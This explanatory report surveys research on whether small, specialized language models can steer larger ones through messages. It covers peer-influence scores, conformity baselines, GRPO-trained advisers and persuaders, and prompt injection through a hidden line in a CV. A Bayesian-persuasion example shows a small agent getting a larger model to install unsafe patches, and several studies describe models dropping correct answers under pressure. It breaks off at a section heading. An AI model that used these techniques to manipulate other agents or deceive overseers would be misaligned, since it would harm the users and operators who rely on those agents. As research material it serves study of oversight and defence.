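# Can small specialized agents steer the behavior of larger models they interact with?

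## What it means for a small agent to steer a larger model

Many AI systems now contain multiple language models that read and act on each other's messages. These models often differ in size, maker and training. A cheap model trained for a single task may be writing to one of the most capable models available. Experiments are needed to determine how far the weaker model can change the stronger one's behavior, and the answer matters to anyone who wants to supervise or subvert powerful models.

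In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, to write a few sentences of advice on how to review a book or film for a particular reader. Each reader had a preferred length, which the request did not mention. One reader, Matei, liked ten-word reviews, and the trained model advised keeping a review of *Frankenstein* to "about 8-10 words". The researchers later gave advice from this model to GPT-5, then one of the strongest models on sale. GPT-5's reviews moved toward the lengths the readers preferred, although the researchers had not altered GPT-5 itself.

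The length of a book review is easy to change. It is less obvious whether, and under what conditions, a weaker model can change the behavior of a stronger one that has already settled on an answer, is bargaining on someone else's behalf, or has conflicting instructions.

### Agents, senders and receivers

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, defines an *agent* as a language model inside software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the outcome and repeat. Experimenters use the word more loosely, often for a model that reads one message and gives one answer. Two agents form a multi-agent system when the behavior of one can depend on the other. Reid and colleagues report that companies seldom connected their agents on purpose in mid-2026. The main exception was coding software, where one agent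 hands parts of a job to several others. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that such arrangements will spread, and that developers will train agents for them instead of relying on clever prompts.

A *small agent* is a model clearly weaker in general ability than the one it interacts with. The "7B" in a model's name means seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Parameter count is only a rough guide to ability, because a newer model can outperform an older one several times its size. Companies also often keep the count for their best models secret. "Small" is relative, so a model with 27 billion parameters is a small agent when paired with GPT-5 but the larger model when paired with a 4-billion-parameter model.

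A *specialized* agent has had extra training for one job, such as persuading, advising or bargaining. Specialized does not mean small, since many of the small agents in the research had no such training and a company could specialize a very large model. The *larger model* is the more capable, general-purpose model in the interaction. The *sender* is the model whose message the other one reads, and the *receiver* is the model whose behavior may change. It is worth checking which of them was larger in each experiment. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* that simulations of opinion among AI agents have often given the agents different personas but the same underlying model, which leaves the effect of a weaker sender unknown.

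A small agent *steers* a larger model when it changes the larger model's behavior in a direction that the agent's makers or users gave it, compared with what the larger model would have done otherwise. This report covers steering through messages. Engineers can also train the larger model on the small one's outputs, which changes the larger model's parameters, or let the small model adjust the larger one's choice of each successive word. Both methods are more invasive, require access to the inside of the larger model, and raise different questions.

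### Coincidence, influence and good evidence

"What the receiver would have done otherwise" takes some work to establish. Language models are partly random, so a receiver may change its answer between two runs with no outside help. Laustsen and colleagues deal with this by repetition. Their receiver first labels a text by itself ten times, for instance as sarcastic or literal. It then sees its own earlier label and explanation next to the opposite label and explanation from the sender, and labels the text ten more times. Let $p_{\text{alone}}$ be the share of runs in which the receiver gave the sender's label by itself, and $p_{\text{after}}$ the share after it read the message. The shift is

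$$\Delta = p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{alone}}$$

If a receiver gives the sender's label in 2 out of 10 runs before seeing the sender's message and in 9 out of 10 after, it has shifted by 0.7. The *influence score* is the average of the positive shifts over many texts, corrected so that different pairs of models are comparable. It runs from 0, where the message has no effect, to 1, where the receiver always switches. Laustsen and colleagues separately count negative shifts, where the message makes the receiver more likely to keep its original answer, and call this backfiring. A receiver's *susceptibility* is how far it moves on average across senders.

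Repetition controls for random noise, but a receiver might still change its answer just because it was asked twice. Laustsen and colleagues therefore also ran pairs in which the sender and receiver already agreed, and almost no answers changed. This makes the second request alone an unlikely explanation for changed answers. However, an agreeing message also reinforces the first answer, so a second request with no message would be a cleaner test.

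Influence becomes steering when somebody chooses, instructs or trains the sender to push in a particular direction. The senders in this experiment gave their answers and reasons, but nobody had told them to persuade anyone, so an influence score doesn't quite measure steering.

The sender may also be right, and a receiver that drops a wrong answer after reading a sound argument is doing what its users would want. The influence score counts this the same as dropping a right answer after reading a bad argument, because the formula doesn't include the correct answer. When a task has a correct answer, researchers can count *harmful revisions*, which are changes that end in a wrong answer. Many tasks don't have a correct answer. For example, a review of *Frankenstein* has no correct length, and steering GPT-5 toward the length Matei likes helped him.

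A stubborn receiver can still be unsafe. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two tests that show why. In one, an agent makes decisions, such as which route to take, from the reports of four scouts. One scout lies at a fixed rate, and only contradictions between the reports can expose it. In the other, the facts that a whole group shares favor the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members should decide the matter for the right one. An agent fails the first test if it believes every scout, and the second if it sides with the apparent consensus. Raising or lowering a receiver's general level of trust helps with one problem but worsens the other.

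### Why a message from another agent has any force

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on everything in the model's *context*, which can include the developer's instructions, the user's request, documents, tool results, and messages from other agents. The model receives all of this as one run of text. Database software can keep commands and stored data strictly apart. David C (2025) explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". In his example, a model scores job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow that line as if it came from the recruiter. This trick is called *prompt injection*.

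So another agent's message is the same kind of input as the receiver's own instructions, but it doesn't necessarily carry the same weight. Developers train models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, in which the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) outranks the user, and the user outranks tool outputs. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's own framework for deciding which instructions apply, the Chain of Command. David C regards this kind of training as an overlay on a technology that makes no such distinction.

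The instruction hierarchy has gaps. Sometimes it isn't clear whether a message is an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email that is plain information in one context but, with identical wording, an implied request to share confidential project details in another. Models also learn fewer than five ranks, according to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), while agents read text from a much wider range of sources. Cruder cues also affect which instruction a model follows. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models conflicting instructions, keeping the wording fixed while varying each instruction's position, chat role and label. All three affected which instruction the model followed. A sender's influence can therefore depend on where a developer's software places its message, independently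 of what the message says.

### How a small model learns to steer

A language model's most important parameters are its *weights*, which training adjusts. *Fine-tuning* continues training a finished model on narrower material to adapt its weights to one job. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples, such as transcripts of skilled negotiators. In *reinforcement learning*, which needs no examples to copy, the model produces outputs, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

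Several of the small agents in this field learned through *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, the model in training writes a group of $G$ outputs, and output $i$ earns a reward $r_i$. The method then scores each output against the rest of its group. In the formula that Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, give for it, the output's "advantage" is

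$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Other terms limit how much the model can change in one step and how far it can drift from a reference version of itself.

In the book-review case, the small model outputs advice, and its reward depends on the review the larger model writes after reading it. For a review of $L$ words and a reader who prefers $P$ words, the reward is $1/(1 + |L-P|/P)$. If Matei prefers 10 words and four pieces of advice lead to reviews of 10, 20, 40 and 40 words, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Their average is 0.5, and the advantages are about 1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8. Training makes the first piece of advice more likely and the last two less likely. After many rounds, the small model has learned which advice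 leads a larger model to write short reviews, without anyone writing that advice for it.

The receiver is *frozen* throughout, meaning that its weights never change. This makes the method practical, because companies sell access to most frontier models through a text interface and outsiders can't get at the weights. GRPO needs only the receiver's replies and some way to score them. Asawa and colleagues kept costs down by training their small model with GPT-4o mini, a cheap receiver, and using GPT-5 afterwards. Whoever writes the reward decides which behavior the small model is trained to produce in the receiver, and the formula can reward mistakes as easily as short reviews.

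### What can make up for lower ability

At least three asymmetries can help a small agent steer a larger model. If only general ability mattered, the small agent would rarely change the larger model's behavior except by happening to be right.

One advantage a small agent can have is training for a single job. An *adviser* is a small model trained to write guidance that a larger model reads before or while it works. Training gives the adviser thousands of attempts at finding words that a larger model acts on, and it may also pick up facts that the larger model lacks, such as Matei's taste in reviews. The advantage is narrow because, as Asawa and colleagues acknowledge, there must be something for the adviser to learn, and there may be nothing on subjects where the larger model is already strong.

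A small model can also steer a larger one because it has been given authority. In the review experiment, the prompt that Asawa and colleagues wrote for the receiver ended with an instruction to follow the adviser's guidance, so GPT-5's compliance is poor evidence that small models are persuasive. Reviewers, which comment on a draft before the larger model revises it, can have similar authority, as can orchestrators, which split up a task and direct other agents. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's statement of how its model Claude should behave, bases trust on a party's role in the conversation, not on the kind of entity it is. An orchestrator acts as an operator or user for the agents below it, and it treats what they send back as information that it need not obey. The document's example has copies of Claude in both roles, but by the same reasoning a small model acting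 as orchestrator could give orders to a much larger one, while the same small model working under a larger orchestrator could only offer it facts and opinions.

The remaining asymmetry is in persistence or numbers. Small models are cheap to run, so one party can run many of them or keep one going for a long time. A *committed agent* repeats one position and never changes it. If the other agents adjust to each other's positions, it steadily moves them toward its own, even if its arguments are poor. A population may then have a *tipping point*, the share of committed agents above which the rest adopt their position.

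Large models can have these advantages too. Someone could train a frontier model to persuade, put it in charge, and run a thousand copies. The advantages help a small agent when the larger model it interacts with lacks them. Whether it lacks them depends on how people have set up the system, which they can change.

### Cheap oversight and cheap sabotage

Agents work faster than people can follow. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can spread through a system before a human has time to step in, and they call for automatic guardrails and controls that scale. A small model could be one of these, since it is cheap enough to run on every step of a larger model's work. To have any effect, its objections must change what the larger model does or reach a person or program that can stop it.

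The same influence would be useful to an attacker. Reid and colleagues expect agents to interact increasingly with other organizations' agents on shared platforms and the open internet, where nobody may know who runs them. If small agents can steer large models, an attacker there doesn't need a frontier model. A free model and a modest training budget might be enough, and Laustsen and colleagues warn that adversarial capability "is not gated by model scale". Anthropic adds that today's agents have had little exposure to senders who intend to exploit them. Making receivers more deferential to small overseers could increase this risk, unless they can also tell an overseer from an impostor.

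## How far a smaller model moves a larger one when they disagree

The simplest way for a small agent to steer a larger model is to disagree with it once, give a reason, and let it answer again. Laustsen and colleagues measured how well this works. Their evidence is unusually direct because in three of their pairings, a clearly weaker model disagreed with a stronger one from the same family: Google's Gemma (4 billion parameters against 27 billion), Meta's Llama (8 billion against 70 billion), and Alibaba's Qwen (7 billion against 72 billion). The seventh model, OpenAI's gpt-oss with 20 billion parameters, had no smaller relative in the experiment.

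### Two rounds and one score

In every task, the models chose between two labels for a short text. They classified 91,964 statements as positive or negative, answered 9,264 commonsense questions with yes or no, and marked 137,454 claims as sarcastic or literal. Sarcasm, which people also struggle to detect, was the hardest because a short claim without its context contains few clues.

In the first round, each model labeled the texts on its own. In the second, the receiver answered again after reading the sender's opposing label and explanation. The two models then swapped roles, so each pair has a score in both directions.

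If a receiver calls a claim "sarcastic" in 10 of 10 trials on its own, then "literal" in 7 of 10 after reading a smaller model's case for "literal", it has shifted by 0.7. If it goes from "literal" in 3 of 10 trials to 1 of 10, it has shifted by −0.2, which counts as backfiring.

The influence score of sender $S$ on receiver $R$ averages the positive shifts over $N$ texts:

$$\Delta_{R \leftarrow S} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\Delta_i^{y} + \Delta_i^{\neg y}\right)$$

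The sum has two terms because a model may give both labels to the same text over ten runs, in which case the sender can argue for either. A receiver that labels the text "literal" in 4 of 10 trials can shift by at most 0.6 toward "literal" and 0.4 toward "sarcastic", so the sum can't exceed 1. If the sender argues only for "literal", Laustsen and colleagues put the shift on the same scale by dividing it by the largest possible shift, so a shift of 0.3 out of a possible 0.6 counts as 0.5.

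The score is an equally weighted average of separate scores for each kind of disagreement, such as when both models are firm in their answers or when the receiver is uncertain. Equal weighting makes the score good for comparing pairs of models, but because some kinds cover thousands of texts and others about twenty, it is a poor estimate of the share of real disagreements that would end in a changed answer.

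### The receiver matters more than the sender

Among the four largest models (20 to 72 billion parameters), most scores were above 0.5 and many were above 0.75. The scores varied mainly with the receiving model. Average susceptibility had a standard deviation of 0.19 across models and tasks, compared with 0.10 for average persuasiveness, which is the same score measured for the sender. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma was the easiest to move on every task, with a susceptibility between 0.78 and 0.89. On sarcasm, gpt-oss was the hardest to move, at 0.28, and it was also a very effective sender.

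Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, where seven models, ranked by mathematical ability, tried to persuade each other in pairs. Weaker receivers were persuaded more often, but making the sender weaker had no such clear effect. A small agent's own lack of ability therefore hinders it little, though it may still fail to persuade a strong receiver.

Laustsen and colleagues found that more confident receivers tended to be easier to sway, with a correlation of 0.61 between how consistently a model labeled texts by itself and how susceptible it was. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma gave about 98% of the sarcasm texts the same label all ten times, but changed its label more readily than any other receiver. In contrast, *Herd Behavior* (2025) had reported that lower self-confidence was associated with more changes toward a peer's answer.

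These two findings can both be true, because *Herd Behavior* compared questions on which one model was more or less sure, while the 0.61 comes from comparing whole models. With four receivers and three tasks, the 0.61 also seems to rest on about a dozen points. Consistency is a doubtful measure of confidence here too. The 27-billion Gemma gave one label to 92% of the texts in the sarcasm set every time, although the set is roughly balanced, so much of its consistency probably came from repeating a default answer, which it had little basis for keeping when given a contrary reason.

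Messages sometimes backfired, moving the receiver away from the sender's position. This happened in about 15% of cases on sarcasm, 12% on commonsense questions and 7% on sentiment, and in more than 40% of cases for some pairs of models. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had the strongest backfiring on all three tasks. Much of the apparent steadiness in its influence scores came from movement away from the sender.

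### What the sender's size changes

Averaged over all pairings within a family, the larger models were more persuasive. Laustsen and colleagues trace this mostly to pairings in which a large model read what a copy of itself had written. When a small model was paired with a large one, the small Gemma and Llama models were about as persuasive as the large ones or more so, but small Qwen models had little effect on large ones.

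That comparison changes two things at once, since the large model is the sender in one direction and the receiver in the other. Given how much depends on the receiver, it is more informative to keep the larger receiver fixed and change who writes to it. Laustsen and colleagues list the scores for each kind of disagreement, and averaging them on the sarcasm task by their own method gives these figures:

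| Larger receiver | Reading its smaller relative | Reading the other families' larger models | Its smaller relative reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | 0.81 (from Gemma 4B) | 0.81 to 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Llama 70B | 0.47 (from Llama 8B) | 0.53 to 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.16 (from Qwen 7B) | 0.13 to 0.53 | 0.49 |

A 4-billion-parameter Gemma moved the 27-billion Gemma about as much as a 70-billion Llama did. The 8-billion Llama looks less impressive than the comparison within its family suggests, because every larger sender moved the 70-billion Llama further than it did. The small Qwen hardly moved its receiver, but neither did the 70-billion Llama. The texts behind each cell differ, so small gaps mean little, but the spread down a column is much wider than the loss from using a small sender.

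A small sender also does better when it argues for an answer the larger model already tends to give. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama argued for the label that the 70-billion-parameter Llama gives most texts anyway, the score was 0.67, compared with 0.15 or lower when it argued against that label.

Small senders also caused stronger backfiring, most clearly in Gemma and Qwen. On sarcasm, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen had a backfiring score of about −0.47 with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen as sender, against −0.29 with a copy of itself. Laustsen and colleagues suggest that receivers treat a poor justification as evidence for their own view. If so, sending a poor justification may work less well for a small agent than sending nothing.

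Other experiments help explain why a receiving model's size is a poor predictor of how easily it is swayed. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters. The peers were scripts that asserted a wrong answer, so no smaller model was involved. The rate at which four unanimous peers overturned a correct answer was unrelated to the receiver's active parameter count (a correlation of 0.01 on the general-knowledge test MMLU), but it fell as the receiver's accuracy rose (−0.64). Across the test's 57 subjects, the correlation with accuracy was −0.92.

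A single wrong peer overturned 11.2% of correct answers on MMLU, 36.5% on GPQA (hard science questions) and 42.5% on SimpleQA (factual recall). Models were more likely to give up answers they could only remember than answers they could work out. The more competent a larger model is at a task, the less a small model can sway it. Labeling sarcasm without context is close to the worst case for the larger model, which is one reason to expect Laustsen and colleagues' scores to run high.

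The remaining evidence on size is mixed. In a four-agent deliberation reported in *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), more capable models were less sensitive to peers, and their confidence in their first position was highest when only some of the others opposed it. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) exposed models to persuasive conversations and found that the 3-billion-parameter Llama gave in almost at once, as expected of a small model. But the larger Qwen model held out less often than the smaller one, in an average of 32.5% of cases at 72 billion parameters and 49.3% at 7 billion. The paper's explanation is that training matters more than size, and that further alignment training may make larger models in a family more agreeable.

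### What in the message does the work

Laustsen and colleagues varied the second-round prompt on the sarcasm task to find out what receivers respond to. Most of these tests paired the 72-billion-parameter Qwen with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so they help explain what influences a receiver but don't test the influence of a small sender.

Deleting the receiver's own earlier answer left the Llama's score at 0.53, but raised the Qwen's from 0.13 to 0.76 and almost eliminated its backfiring. Deleting the explanations on both sides and leaving only the labels had a similar effect on the Qwen, whose score rose to 0.53, while the Llama's fell slightly to 0.45. The Qwen seems to have been hard to move because it could see its previous answer and the reasons for it. A developer who trims an agent's notes to save money could remove this protection without noticing.

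The last test paired the 70-billion-parameter Llama with the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss and swapped the two sides' text, so that the receiver saw the other model's label and explanation as its own and its own as the peer's. With the text swapped, the Llama's score as receiver fell from 0.58 to 0.43, and gpt-oss's rose from 0.11 to 0.39. Both models gave more weight to what gpt-oss had written, whichever side it appeared on. Explanations from gpt-oss averaged 23 words and argued for the label, while the Llama's averaged 7 and often just asserted it.

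A longer message can be more persuasive without being better argued, though. Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing a sender's reasoning with other text of the same length. Senders persuaded receivers 46.3% of the time when they sent only their final message, and 65.8% of the time when they also sent their reasoning. The rate was 62.3% when meaningless padding replaced the reasoning, and 70.9% when the repeated conclusion replaced it. Content still mattered, because substituting another model's reasoning on the same question cut the rate to 32.4%. But any small model can produce padding and repetition, so a weak sender can make its messages more persuasive without reasoning any better.

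Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, looked more closely at how a message acts on the reader. They ran groups of three agents, all copies of one model, with three open models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, so again nobody was larger than anybody else. Their measure is the margin between the peer's answer $Y$ and the receiver's earlier answer $X$:

$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X)$$

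On Qwen3.5-9B, the peer's bare answer raised this margin by 0.59, and the peer's reasoning without the answer raised it by 1.31, which is 69% of the two increases combined. The answer alone multiplied the odds of $Y$ over $X$ by about 1.8, and the reasoning alone by about 3.7.

When Batra and colleagues relabeled a peer's text as the receiver's own earlier response, without changing its wording, the margin moved toward that text by 0.75 to 1.30, depending on the model. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt had an effect about forty times smaller. The labeling result fits what happened when the 72-billion-parameter Qwen lost its own earlier answer, and it suggests that a small agent could easily influence a larger model if it can write into that model's notes.

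The prompt's description of a peer can also raise or lower that peer's influence. Batra and colleagues introduced the peer as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. Record affected influence more than status did in all three models, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. A specialized agent with a good record in its one job could therefore gain influence if the prompt accurately describes that record.

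Models also followed peers less often when the peers were labeled as members of another group, even when the group was arbitrary. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group label, 6.9% when they were labeled as coming from a different model family, and 4.2% when they were labeled as belonging to a different, arbitrary color group. A small agent from another company may therefore lose influence just because the prompt says where it comes from. Asking the models to reason before answering halved the adoption rate for unlabeled peers to 6.7%.

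### Would the larger model have changed its answer anyway?

The main objection to these numbers is that language models change their answers even when nobody disagrees with them. In a task with two labels, a model that disagrees with the sender can only switch to the sender's label, so instability would look the same as influence.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro test. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each one answered again in three separate conditions, always starting from its first answer: after only a request to reconsider, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

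When asked to reconsider without any peer information, the copies changed 37.0% of their 5,200 answers. When they saw each other's answers, they changed 46.9%, and more than half of those would also have changed without peer information. Counting every change after a peer's message as influence would therefore greatly overstate it. Hao and colleagues then kept only the 3,277 cases in which the answer had not changed without peer information. In 29.3% of these, the agent switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers. That figure is probably a little high, since an answer that stays the same after one request to reconsider may change after the next.

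The baseline varies too much to subtract 37 points from other studies' results. On a different set of questions, Hao and colleagues found that 8.8% of answers changed when the instruction was to "answer again" and 16.7% when it was to "reconsider". On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers without peers, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed its answers less often when it could see its peers' answers.

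Still, a rough calculation suggests that some of the small-to-large results could survive. Subtracting 0.37 from the sarcasm scores leaves about 0.44 for the small Gemma, 0.10 for the small Llama and nothing for the small Qwen. This subtraction is probably too large. Hao and colleagues used questions on which GPT-4o disagreed with itself, whereas the 27-billion-parameter Gemma almost never disagreed with itself on sarcasm, and Laustsen and colleagues' receivers barely moved when the second message agreed with them. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) found that simply asking six models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters to double-check changed 10.3% of their correct answers. Subtracting a baseline of that size would leave the small Gemma and the small Llama with most of their effect.

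However, most of what looks like one agent persuading another may be a model reacting to an answer that happens to be in its context. Hu and Qu inserted six lines asserting a wrong answer with no speaker attached, and 66.5% of the models' correct answers became wrong. The rate was 57.4% when they attributed the lines to six numbered people and 79.4% when they attributed them to a panel of expert professors. It was only 15.2% when the lines asserted an option that did not exist.

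This hardly matters to someone who wants to steer a larger model, since a small agent can put an answer in the context as well as anyone. But it weakens the idea that the agent is doing anything clever. In Hu and Qu's test, a wrong answer from an unknown web page overturned 74.8% of correct answers, more than the same answer did when it came from the six numbered people.

Batra and colleagues also used a matched control. Agents in a reflection condition went through the same questions for the same number of rounds, but without the other agents' messages. For answers that changed, the researchers forced the agent to answer right after reading, before it wrote any reasoning. On Qwen3.5-9B, the forced answer already matched the eventual new answer in 65.4% of changes that followed a peer's message, against 22.3% of changes in the reflection condition. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama-3.1-8B,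 and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma-4-E4B. Changes that follow a peer's message are thus different in kind from ordinary wavering, and the new answer is often predictable before the receiver writes its reasons.

### Whether the change is an improvement

The influence score ignores which answer is correct, so Laustsen and colleagues report accuracy separately. They use the F1 score, which combines the share of texts given a label that should have it with the share of texts that should have the label and get it. Exchanging messages helped most on sarcasm, the hardest task, and generally reduced accuracy on sentiment, the easiest. Small models gained more from large models' messages than large models gained from small models' messages. So a small model can change a larger one's judgments fairly often without improving them much.

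Of the 960 switches to a peer's answer in Hao and colleagues' study, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 created one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. After adjusting for how many peers supported each answer and counting only cases in which a correct peer was available, they found that helpful switches were more common than harmful ones by about 9 percentage points. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) concluded the opposite, that wrong peers do more harm than correct peers do good. It suggests one possible reason, which is that its peers gave labels without explanations. That can't fully explain the different results, because Hao and colleagues found their pattern even when agents saw only answers. The adjustment for peer support may account for some of the difference.

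Discussion also has to improve accuracy more than asking several models and taking a vote, which takes less computation. Batra and colleagues compared three rounds of discussion with a majority vote of the three agents' first answers. Discussion was 1.2 points more accurate for Qwen and Gemma, and 0.5 points for Llama, which was too small to distinguish from zero. They describe the vote as matched in computation, but it uses only the first answers, so a fairer comparison is reflection, where each agent reconsiders its answer alone. Only Llama clearly did better with discussion than with reflection, and that was because reflection had made it worse. All three agents also agreed on a wrong answer more often after discussion than after reflection, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama. Hao and colleagues found that sharing full reasoning used 57% more tokens but did not improve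 the accuracy of the group's majority vote, which was 77.35% with or without it.

### From open models to frontier ones

Laustsen and colleagues tested a single exchange in which two models chose between two labels. A real agent might argue for many turns, and a larger model that resists the first message may give in by the fourth. In the conversations in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen held its position on a hate-speech task until turn 3.8 on average, so a single exchange would have missed many of its changes. Open-ended work, however, could make the larger model harder to sway, because a model writing a program can run it to check whether an objection is right.

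The models were also open, and the researchers stored each weight in only 4 bits to save memory. This compression, called quantization, can change a model's behavior in ways that are hard to predict. None of the receivers was nearly as capable as the strongest models on sale in 2026.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) provides indirect evidence from tests of 11 closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on short moral cases. After the model gave its verdict, a user replied with one line of disagreement, which a matched control left out. When the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, Anthropic's Opus 5 did not move, but the smaller Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often than in the control, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini did so 38.1 points more often. Effects were several times larger on cases where a model's own answers were split, which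 supports the finding in *Herd Behavior*.

The disagreement came from a user. Developers train these models to rank users above other agents, so a small agent saying the same thing might have less effect. But the range from zero to 38 points resembles what Laustsen and colleagues found among open models. A single sentence easily moves some frontier models but not others, and the only way to find out whether it will move a particular receiver is to test that model.

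## Training a small model to persuade

The small senders in those single exchanges had no practice at persuading, but reinforcement learning can provide it. The effect of this training is best measured by comparing the same small model before and after training, with the same receiver. This comparison also largely controls for answers that would have changed anyway, because the receiver has the same number of chances to change its position with both versions.

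### What a sender gains by choosing what to reveal

In 2011, the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow set out *Bayesian persuasion*, a theory of persuasion between rational parties. A sender chooses what to reveal so that the receiver's updated belief favors the sender's goal. The receiver knows that goal and the rule the sender uses to decide what to reveal.

Suppose a small agent tests 100 software patches and a larger model decides which ones to install. Both have the totals, 30 safe and 70 unsafe, but only the small agent has the result for each patch. The larger model installs a patch if there is at least a 50% chance that it is safe. Without a report it installs none, since each patch has a 30% chance of being safe. With a full report it installs the 30 safe patches.

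Now suppose that somebody rewards the small agent for every installation. It announces that it will recommend all 30 safe patches and 30 of the unsafe ones, picked at random. For a recommended patch,

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{recommended}) = \frac{30}{30 + 30} = 0.5$$

so the larger model installs all 60, half of them unsafe, without making any mistake in its reasoning. The small agent can't do better than this. If it recommended one more unsafe patch, the probability would fall below one half and the larger model would install nothing. In general, the receiver's beliefs must average out to what it believed at the start. Here that is $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3$.

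A small agent can persuade a larger model without being cleverer, but it needs information that the larger model lacks and a rule for sharing it that the larger model trusts it to follow. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, based their experiments on this theory, but the experiments match it only loosely. Their persuaders argued about debate topics, where there is little private information to reveal, and nothing held them to a rule announced in advance. They were rewarded for how far they moved the receiver toward their side, regardless of the truth. The theory also predicts that undecided receivers are the easiest to influence, but Cheng and You found the largest gains when the receiver already had medium to high confidence in the claim.

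### Two 3-billion-parameter persuaders

Cheng and You trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the sender, on about 2,700 examples. The receiver was a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama, which gave its stance on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". Over three rounds of conversation, the untrained sender moved the receiver by 0.21 points on average, and the trained one by 0.38. A single message had almost no effect before training (−0.01) or after it (0.03).

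Training also improved the sender's results against two receivers it had not been trained on. Its three-round gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67 on Mistral-7B, but only from 0.80 to 0.86 on Qwen2.5-7B. Cheng and You take this as a sign that the sender had learned more than the quirks of one receiver. Still, the untrained sender's gain on Mistral was more than three times the trained sender's gain on the Llama. As in the single exchanges, the choice of receiver affected the results more than any change to the sender.

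The trained 3-billion-parameter model was still well behind the frontier models of the time. Against the same 8-billion-parameter Llama and with no special training, GPT-4o gained 0.62 points, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.04 and DeepSeek-R1 1.27. The trained model scored less than a third as high as DeepSeek-R1.

Han, Liu and You (2025) got the opposite ranking on the same receiver in *ToMAP*. They also trained 3-billion-parameter models, but this time against Qwen2.5-7B. They gave each persuader a prompt to list objections the receiver might have, and a small classifier that estimated how strongly the receiver currently agreed with each objection. The classifier picked the right one of five attitudes 60% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-4o on the same task.

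Models sometimes agree with both a claim and its opposite, so Han and colleagues asked about both. If the receiver rates the claim $Q$ and its opposite $\neg Q$ from 0 to 4, its agreement is

$$S = 0.5 + \frac{s(Q) - s(\neg Q)}{8}$$

A receiver that rates the claim 1 and its opposite 3 scores 0.25. If it rates both 2 after the conversation, it scores 0.5, a shift of 25 points. To check these ratings, human experts read 100 of the conversations and judged the receiver's attitude themselves. They agreed with the receiver's own rating in 78% of cases.

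Against the 8-billion-parameter Llama, Han and colleagues' trained 3-billion-parameter Llama produced an average shift of 18.9 points, compared with 8.3 for DeepSeek-R1. Differences in set-up might explain why this reverses Cheng and You's result. Han and colleagues had about 18,200 training examples, far more than Cheng and You. They also capped each argument at 200 tokens and told persuaders not to use unverified evidence, which may have limited DeepSeek-R1. The training took little compute, running for about 22 hours on five graphics cards (200 steps of roughly 400 seconds each).

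Training also made Qwen2.5-3B better at shifting two much stronger receivers, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and GPT-4o mini. Before training, it shifted them by 2.5 and 4.8 points, respectively. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 7.7 and 10.9, and the full method with both aids gave 12.1 and 10.8. The aids did not help without training. When the untrained model got the same information about its opponent, its score against Qwen2.5-7B stayed at about 8.

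Transfer can also fail. On Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, reinforcement learning without the aids cut Qwen2.5-3B's average shift from 21.5 points to 16.2, and the full method raised it only slightly, to 22.0. Training without the aids did help the 3-billion-parameter Llama, whose shift on Phi-4 rose from 19.2 to 28.6. Training a persuader on one receiver therefore doesn't guarantee that it will do better on another.

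### A reward for every turn

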